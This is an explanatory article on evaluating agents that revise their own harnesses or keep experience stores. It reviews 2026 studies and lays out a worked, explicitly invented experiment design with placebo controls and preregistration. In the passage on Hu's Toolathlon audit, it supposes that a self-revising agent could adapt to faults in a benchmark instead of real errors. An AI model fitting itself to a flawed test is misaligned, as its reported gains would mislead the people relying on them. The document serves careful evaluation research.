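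### The same budget spent on attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared revising the harness with using the computation for repeated attempts at each task. Each method had a budget of five attempts or revisions per task on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. One baseline made five independent attempts, and another made five in sequence, each informed by the one before. AHE revised one harness for all the tasks, while another method revised the harness separately for each task.

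The table shows averages over three models. With the benchmark's tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Otherwise, the agent chose its answer itself or submitted its last attempt.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts in sequence | 69.3% | 87.1% |
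| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Revision never beat the best simple baseline. With the tests, the shared revised harness averaged only 69.7% per attempt, so most of its rise to 79.0% came from making several attempts.

A reusable harness should have an advantage over retries on future tasks, because retries would have to start from scratch. The researchers tested this directly by revising the harness on 45 tasks, choosing a version on ten others and testing it on the remaining 34. Average success was 63.2% both before and after the revisions, so the test showed no gain.

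This result seems to conflict with *Beneath the Surface*, where AHE improved on test tasks. But AHE had only five rounds here, while its best Terminal-Bench versions in that study came from generations 18 and 20. Both test sets are also small. Five rounds apparently aren't enough for AHE to improve on test tasks, though it is less clear that 20 are.

Revision helped more in games with unfamiliar rules. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover the rules and the goal, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its harness while playing, with the same limit on actions. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Revising only the memory raised the scores to 59.3 and 25.9, so memory accounted for about half of the gain with Opus and less than a third with Terra. The rest came from new skills, tools and control code, including a tool that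 compares successive screens. On five longer games and simulations from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

These harnesses adapted to one game at a time, so the gains are evidence of improvement within the same game. They don't show that a harness revised in one game would help in the next.

### A second round of revision

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether three methods of revising an agent could produce repeated gains over two rounds. GEPA revised only the prompt, and Meta Harness revised the code. RELAI-VCL, which rejects any candidate revision that fails tasks the agent could already solve, did best. All three researchers work at RELAI.ai, the company behind RELAI-VCL.

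In the first round, each method had 200 attempts to improve an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added ten new tasks and tested the revised agents before any further revision. In the second round, each method had another 200 attempts to improve its agent on all 22 tasks. Every test ran each task twice. The lifelong average is the mean of the three scores.

| Test | No revision | GEPA | Meta Harness | RELAI-VCL |
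|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, after round 1 | 62.5% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 79.2% |
| 22 tasks, after round 1 | 56.8% | 54.5% | 68.2% | 72.7% |
| 22 tasks, after round 2 | 56.8% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| Lifelong average | 58.7% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 76.4% |

The researchers conclude that only RELAI-VCL's gains compounded. But its rise from 72.7% to 77.3% in the second round is a difference of two results out of 44 (two attempts at each of 22 tasks). GEPA's apparent harm to new tasks is even less certain, since it scored one result below the unrevised agent across all 22 tasks.

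In the study's results, Meta Harness also transferred positively to unseen tasks, although one caption describes RELAI-VCL as the only method that did. After the first round, Meta Harness scored 68.2% on the 22 tasks, compared with 56.8% for the unrevised agent. Subtracting the results for the first 12 tasks implies that Meta Harness solved 70% of attempts at the ten new tasks, compared with 65% for RELAI-VCL and 50% without revision.

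The second-round scores come from tasks that the methods had just used for revision, so they don't measure whether repeated revision keeps improving performance on held-out tasks. GEPA's prompt, for example, grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly through lessons about particular tasks, which may not help on unseen ones. A proper test would need a new set of unseen tasks after each round and several runs of each method.

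Wang, Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from held-out tasks. They had A-Evolve revise each of their 16 final agents three times, starting from the same version each time. In each of the four settings, the highest-scoring agent was not the one that gained most. In one setting, MiniSWE on the banking tasks, all four agents got worse on average. The experiment counted every revision, including those a gate would have rejected, so the full loop might have avoided some of the losses.

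Longer searches also tend to gain most at the beginning, and later gains are smaller and less frequent. *CoEvoBench* (2026) tested models that improve an agent by revising its harness and training its model. In 25 of the 28 runs that beat the original system, the first candidate brought the largest gain. Where a run produced five or more candidates, those in the second half of the remaining search were less than half as likely to beat the previous best score as those in the first half.

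### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to decide what to revise. It also assumes that an agent that is better at coding will be better at revising itself, which is plausible for coding tasks but not for tasks such as reviewing papers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed procedure by building hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the tasks and the other revises the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, the method for selecting parent agents, the evaluation and the model's weights stay fixed.

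The researchers first ran hyperagents on two other kinds of task, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. To test whether they had become better at improving agents in general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The revising part stayed frozen and produced 50 new versions of the task part. The measure is

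$$\text{imp@}50 = s(A^*) - s(A)$$

where $A$ is the starting agent and $A^*$ the version with the best validation score, both scored on test problems. The table shows medians over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What came from the earlier tasks | Gain after 50 versions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.130) |
| Task part only | 0.100 (0.000 to 0.560) |
| Revising part only | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
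| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

This is the clearest evidence here of a gain in the ability to improve. The revised improver did far better than the original when both started from the same agent and produced the same number of versions. During the earlier tasks, it had built an experience store for revising agents, with a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked and why.

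However, this gain was probably easier to achieve than it looks. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, not because it couldn't grade mathematics. Much of the 0.630 may come from fixing the format, which the original improver usually failed to do. When the researchers let the revising part change as well and ran 200 iterations, hyperagents from the earlier tasks reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience from the earlier tasks therefore helped the improver early on but gave it no clear advantage by the end.

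Another experiment started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that had no problem with the format. After 200 iterations with a transferred improver, the best version scored 0.700 on the test set, compared with 0.670 for ProofAutoGrader. On the full benchmark, which includes problems used in the search, the best version scored 0.601 and ProofAutoGrader scored 0.561. Testing whether the improver's earlier experience contributed to this one modest gain would require starting the original improver from the same grader.

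*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares an agent designed by people with a version of it produced by 50 steps of self-improvement. Each served as the improver in three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same agent. Runs with the self-improved version approached their final scores after about 20 steps, while runs with the original took about 40. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because each improver had only three runs. Even a clear result would not show whether the next generation would improve by as much. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the general point that gains in an improver over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

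Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), looked for the same ability in a system closer to an ordinary experience store. It extended ACE, in which the agent's playbook grows by small edits and carries over from task to task. In ACE, the model that updates the playbook has no memory of how its earlier edits turned out. Hu gave this model a lasting memory of its own, in two versions, one of which had first practised with retries. The agents then attempted each task only once.

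Neither version reliably outperformed the matching ACE-style baseline on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. With a smaller model, the playbook became much larger and the agent did worse. Hu also tested ordinary ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that didn't adapt.

Hu audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, to find out what the agents could have learned from their failures. Hu found problems in the benchmark itself in all 74 tasks, and confirmed a mistake by the agent in only 35. In the other 39, Hu confirmed no mistake for the agent to correct, so a system that revises itself after every failure could adapt to faults in the test. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, the audit doesn't show how common such problems are in the whole benchmark.

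## A worked design for one experiment

Suppose the shop owner wants to know whether the agent's notes make it better at its job. One experiment can check most of the explanations for an improvement other than learning, such as extra computation or requests that nearly copy earlier ones. The experiment and its results are invented, but the studies cited are real.

The closest precedent is a study of simulated driving. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) let an agent practise for eight episodes, froze its store of experiences and tested it on 100 new episodes of merging onto a motorway. With the first set of practice episodes, two kinds of store raised the share of merges without a collision from 51% to 66% and 67%. With each of nine other practice sets, both stores did worse than no store. A placebo of irrelevant text, matched in length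 to one store's prompts, raised the share to 80%. A tester who used only the first practice set and no placebo would have reported a gain of about 15 points. The study used one simulator and mainly one small model, GPT-4o mini, so its numbers may not carry over to a web agent, but a web-agent test can also use several practice sets and a placebo.

### Tasks and arms

The owner collects 300 requests from 75 templates, four from each. Fifty templates supply the 200 stream tasks, and the other 25 supply the 100 held-out tasks. Nobody looks at the held-out tasks while developing the agent. The tester runs a pilot on a few dozen requests from additional templates to fix bugs and set the step limits.

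Four versions of the agent, the arms of the experiment, work through the stream.

| Arm | What the agent does | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No store | Works with up to 15 steps | 75,000 |
| Budget-matched | Works without a store, with up to 21 steps | 95,000 |
| Placebo | Writes notes, but reads irrelevant ones | 95,000 |
| Live | Writes notes and reads them | 95,000 |

After request 200, the tester freezes the stores of the live agent and the placebo agent. The tester then runs all four agents on the held-out tasks and compares the live agent with the other three.

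The placebo agent makes the same calls as the live agent to judge episodes and write notes. But the harness replaces each retrieved note with one of similar length about a different website, such as a library's booking system, and leaves the heading and instructions around it unchanged.

The choice of placebo text affects the success rate. In Jia and Li's test, success ranged from 59% to 80% across four irrelevant texts. Removing a remark that the text was safe to ignore lowered success by 5 points with one kind of content and by 24 with another. The tester therefore prepares four sets of irrelevant notes and uses each in three of the orders.

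### Twelve orders

The tester shuffles the stream into 12 orders. Every arm goes through each order once, which gives 48 runs. Arms that have a store start each run with it empty, and the shop resets before every task.

All four arms run an order at the same time, in case the provider changes the model during the experiment. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build and revise game-playing harnesses in 27 independent runs. Their provider gave no dated model versions, so they couldn't rule out unannounced updates.

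The number of orders needed depends on how much the difference between two paired runs varies. If that difference has a standard deviation of 4 points and the true gap is 4 points, the earlier formula for the number of runs, applied to paired differences, gives eight orders. About two more are needed because the standard deviation is itself an estimate, so twelve orders leave a small reserve.

A standard deviation of 4 points is realistic for some stores. On WebArena's 182 shop-admin tasks, Ye and colleagues' measurements imply a standard deviation of about 3.9 points for the difference between AWM and no store, and 3.0 for the difference between ReasoningBank and no store, if the runs are independent. Scores vary far more with other stores. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had an agent write three ACE playbooks from the same AppWorld tasks in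 different orders. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with these playbooks, and 78.4 without one. With that much variation, detecting a 4-point gap would take more than 300 orders. If the pilot shows similar variation, the owner should first make the store more stable.

### Decisions before the first run

The tester writes these decisions down and dates them before the first run.

| Decision | Choice |
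|---|---|
| Main measure | Average success on the stream, live minus placebo |
| Secondary measures | Live minus budget-matched, growth of the live–placebo gap, live minus placebo on held-out tasks |
| Margin | 2 points, the smallest gain worth having |
| Exclusions | Only tasks that the website or model provider prevented |
| Stopping point | After 12 complete orders |

The notes count as helpful if the 95% interval for the main measure lies above zero, and as worthwhile if it lies above 2 points. Their content counts as irrelevant in practice if the 90% interval lies between −2 and +2 points. *What to Admit and How to Present* similarly required in advance that a memory system reduce harm by at least 10 points without lowering task accuracy by more than 3 points.

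Choosing the main measure after the experiment could reverse the conclusion. In Jia and Li's test, the agent avoided collisions more often with irrelevant text than with either store, partly because the irrelevant text made it brake earlier. A stricter measure also required the agent to finish in time and at a reasonable speed. On that measure, the irrelevant text scored 29%, and the two stores scored 67% and 45% with the first practice set.

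If the website or the provider fails, the harness repeats the task before starting the next one, up to three times. If the task still has no score, the tester drops it from all arms for that task order. An agent that gets stuck or runs out of steps has failed, and the tester doesn't repeat a task that already has a valid score. Lehmann and Vahdati needed 2,130 attempts for 2,025 evaluations, but each evaluation had exactly one clean attempt, so they couldn't have picked the better of two scores.

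Exclusions that depend on the agent's performance are riskier. Xu and colleagues left out 136 of 12,624 episodes in *Experience Rot*, 127 of them because the agent never completed the earlier task meant to give it experience. This made sense for their question, but in the shop it would remove failures that may have put bad notes into the memory store.

The fixed stopping point prevents the tester from checking after every order and stopping as soon as the result looks significant, which would produce false gains far more often than 5% of the time. If the plan has to change, the report should disclose the change. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the main run used a different agent and outcome from those in the plan. The paper discloses this, doesn't count the run as a test of the original hypothesis, and adds a new run that follows the plan.

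### Results on the stream

| Arm | Average success | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 50.0% | – |
| Budget-matched | 53.0% | +3.0 |
| Placebo | 53.5% | +0.5 |
| Live | 57.5% | +4.0 |

The raw gain is 7.5 points, or 15 more requests out of 200. Only 4.0 points, or eight requests, separate the live agent from the placebo agent. The standard deviation of this difference across the 12 orders is 4 points, which gives a 95% interval of

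$$4.0 \pm 2.20 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 4.0 \pm 2.5$$

or about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The factor 2.20 comes from the t distribution for 12 differences. By the rule set in advance, the content of the notes helps, but the experiment hasn't established that it helps by at least 2 points.

The interval accounts for variation from new task orders and newly built stores, but only on the same 200 tasks. To extend it to other tasks, the tester can resample whole templates as well as whole runs, or fit a statistical model that separates the sources of variation, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend in a report for the US standards institute NIST.

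### Why the parts need not add up

The differences between neighbouring rows of the table are 3.0 points for extra computation, 0.5 for added text and 4.0 for content, so they automatically add up to the live agent's 7.5-point gain. The 3.0 points aren't necessarily part of that gain, because the budget-matched agent gained them by taking extra steps that the live agent never took. They show what an agent could have gained by using the same number of tokens without a store.

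The value of the notes also depends on what else the agent has. Two further arms with a raised step limit, and therefore a larger budget, might complete the picture like this:

| | 15 steps | 21 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo notes | 53.5% | 56.0% |
| Real notes | 57.5% | 58.0% |

Real notes add 4.0 points at the lower step limit and 2.0 at the higher one. Extra steps add 2.5 points with placebo notes and 0.5 with real ones. The separate effects of 4.0 and 2.5 points sum to 6.5, but real notes and extra steps together add only 4.5. A note on where to find the sales report saves the agent a search, so it has less use for extra steps.

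Two changes that each help alone can do harm together. With the first practice set, Jia and Li's driving agent avoided collisions in 51% of episodes with neither change, 67% with one of the stores alone, and 73% with a shorter irrelevant text alone. With both changes, it avoided collisions in at most 30%.

The opposite happened when Xue and colleagues made five changes to the Hermes framework. On tasks that required replacing outdated information, the changes' separate effects on the on-off gap add up to −0.10, but making all five together raised the gap by 0.12. That rise is uncertain because the modified version's gap had a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs.

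### Does the gap grow?

To see whether the notes become more useful as they accumulate, the tester divides each run into quarters.

| Requests | Placebo | Live | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 53.6% | 54.1% | 0.5 |
| 51–100 | 53.2% | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| 101–150 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 5.5 |
| 151–200 | 53.4% | 59.9% | 6.5 |

The difference in differences is 6.5 − 0.5 = 6.0 points. The small gap in the first quarter is reassuring, because a nearly empty store can't help much. A large gap then would suggest that the two arms differ in something besides the notes.

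Each quarter contains only 50 tasks, so the growth in the gap varies more between task orders than the average gap does. With a standard deviation of 9 points, the 95% interval for the growth is 0.3 to 11.7 points. The gap probably widened, but the amount is very uncertain, and the apparent levelling-off at the end may be chance. Yang and colleagues track change more directly in PATH-Bench by repeating one probe task every 6 to 12 tasks without letting it update the store. This keeps the difficulty constant but requires extra episodes.

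Near copies could also explain the growth. With four requests per template in random order, about a third of the first 50 requests share a template with an earlier request, compared with almost all of the last 50.

### A held-out gain of 2.5 points

The held-out tasks have no near copies in the stream. The agent solves 54.5% of them with the frozen live store and 52.0% with the frozen placebo store, a gain of 2.5 points. The gain has a standard deviation of 5 points across the 12 pairs of stores, so its 95% interval is −0.7 to 5.7 points.

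The best estimate is that the notes help with new kinds of request, but the result is also compatible with no help. The interval also includes the 4.0 points gained on the stream, so the notes may help as much with new kinds of request as they did there. If the true gain is 2.5 points, the tester would need about 33 orders for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The tester should compare the final store with the last quarter of the stream, where the gap was 6.5 points, rather than with the stream average. The drop from 6.5 to 2.5 suggests that more than half of the late benefit depends on requests that resemble earlier ones. The tester should calculate this drop within each order and report an interval for it. Lehmann and Vahdati made a similar comparison for revised harnesses, whose scores rose by 8.42 points on the games used for revision and by 2.80 on 20 other games. The interval for the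 gain on the other games, −1.44 to 7.35, includes zero, but the interval for the difference between the two gains, 1.78 to 9.77, excludes it. The evidence that the gain was smaller on the other games is therefore stronger than the evidence that there was any gain on them.

The notes look useful to the shop owner as long as customers and staff keep sending similar requests, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the same benefit when the owner adds a new line of work.

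### Three other outcomes

The same raw gain of 7.5 points could lead to quite different conclusions.

| Outcome | No store | Budget-matched | Placebo | Live | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 50.0% | 53.0% | 53.5% | 57.5% | +2.5 |
| Placebo catches up | 50.0% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 57.5% | +0.3 |
| Extra steps catch up | 50.0% | 57.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% | +2.5 |
| Notes harm new tasks | 50.0% | 53.0% | 53.5% | 57.5% | −4.0 |

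If the placebo reaches 57.0%, most of the gain comes from the added text or the instructions around it. The owner should then try a short fixed instruction. A 15-token sentence telling Jia and Li's agent to drive defensively raised the share of merges without a collision to 98%, more than any of the retrieved memories or irrelevant texts. A placebo score of 57.0% still wouldn't prove the notes' content useless. The 90% interval for the remaining 0.5-point difference would run from −1.6 to 2.6, just beyond the 2-point margin, and showing equivalence within that margin would take about 36 orders.

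If extra steps reach 57.5%, the notes still contain useful information, since they beat the placebo by 4.0 points. But the owner could get the same success rate by raising the step limit, without maintaining a store. The notes would be the better choice only if they saved time, or if the owner could stop writing new ones and so use fewer tokens.

In the last case, the 95% interval for the held-out loss is about −7.2 to −0.8, so the notes hurt performance on unfamiliar requests. The owner could use the notes only on requests from known templates, or look for the harmful ones. Pham and colleagues look for harmful lessons by dividing a playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and including each block at random in practice episodes. Comparing episodes with and without a block gives its average effect across different combinations of the other blocks. Leaving out one block at a time would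 take 4.5 times as many episodes for the same precision.

In one playbook, the most harmful block included a rule to always submit an answer when finishing a task, though many tasks called for no answer. The agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks with such rules and 37.5% without them. The model that maintained the playbook had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

### Episodes, costs and a cheaper version

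Each run has 300 episodes, 200 in the stream and 100 held out, so the experiment needs 4 × 12 × 300 = 14,400 episodes. Including the extra tokens in three arms, this would cost about $530 at the 3 cents per episode that Ye and colleagues paid with GPT-5-mini, or about $4,200 at the 24 cents that GPT-5.6 Sol cost in the tests of Hippo. Less stable methods cost much more to test. Lehmann and Vahdati calculate that detecting a 3-point gain from revised harnesses would take 126 independent runs and about $85,000.

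An owner with less money should remove arms before removing orders.

| Version | Episodes | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Live and placebo, stream only | 4,800 | Total gain, advantage over extra steps, help with new templates |
| Live and budget-matched, stream only | 4,800 | Total gain, effect of the notes' content, help with new templates |
| Live and placebo, stream only, six orders | 2,400 | The same as the first version, and gains below about 6 points |

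The first version keeps the main measure at full precision with only a third of the episodes, and it can still estimate how much the gap grows. The second suits an owner who only wants to know whether the store is a good use of tokens, not why. Halving the orders loses the most information. With six orders and the same standard deviation, the interval around a 4.0-point gain would run from −0.2 to 8.2, so the experiment could no longer show that the notes help.

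### Reporting checklist

Published evaluations often omit details a reader would need to interpret such results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight agent-benchmark papers gave the cost of running the model, and none fully identified the software environment, though only one person did the scoring. General guidance covers part of the gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, includes preregistration and checks for test material in the training data. A report on an experience store should also cover what the agent kept and how the store changed:

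- the model version and dates, prompts, tools, step limits and an exact copy of the environment
- where the tasks came from, how the tester split them, and whether anyone used them during development
- what feedback reached the store, and whether it came from a true checker or a model
- the score of every arm, with tokens and cost per task, including the cost of writing and reading notes
- the number of orders and independently built stores, with the result of each run
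- the placebo texts, and how often the agent retrieved real notes
- results by quarter and on held-out tasks
- every repeated or excluded episode, with the reason
- the dated plan, any departures from it, and any analysis added after seeing the results
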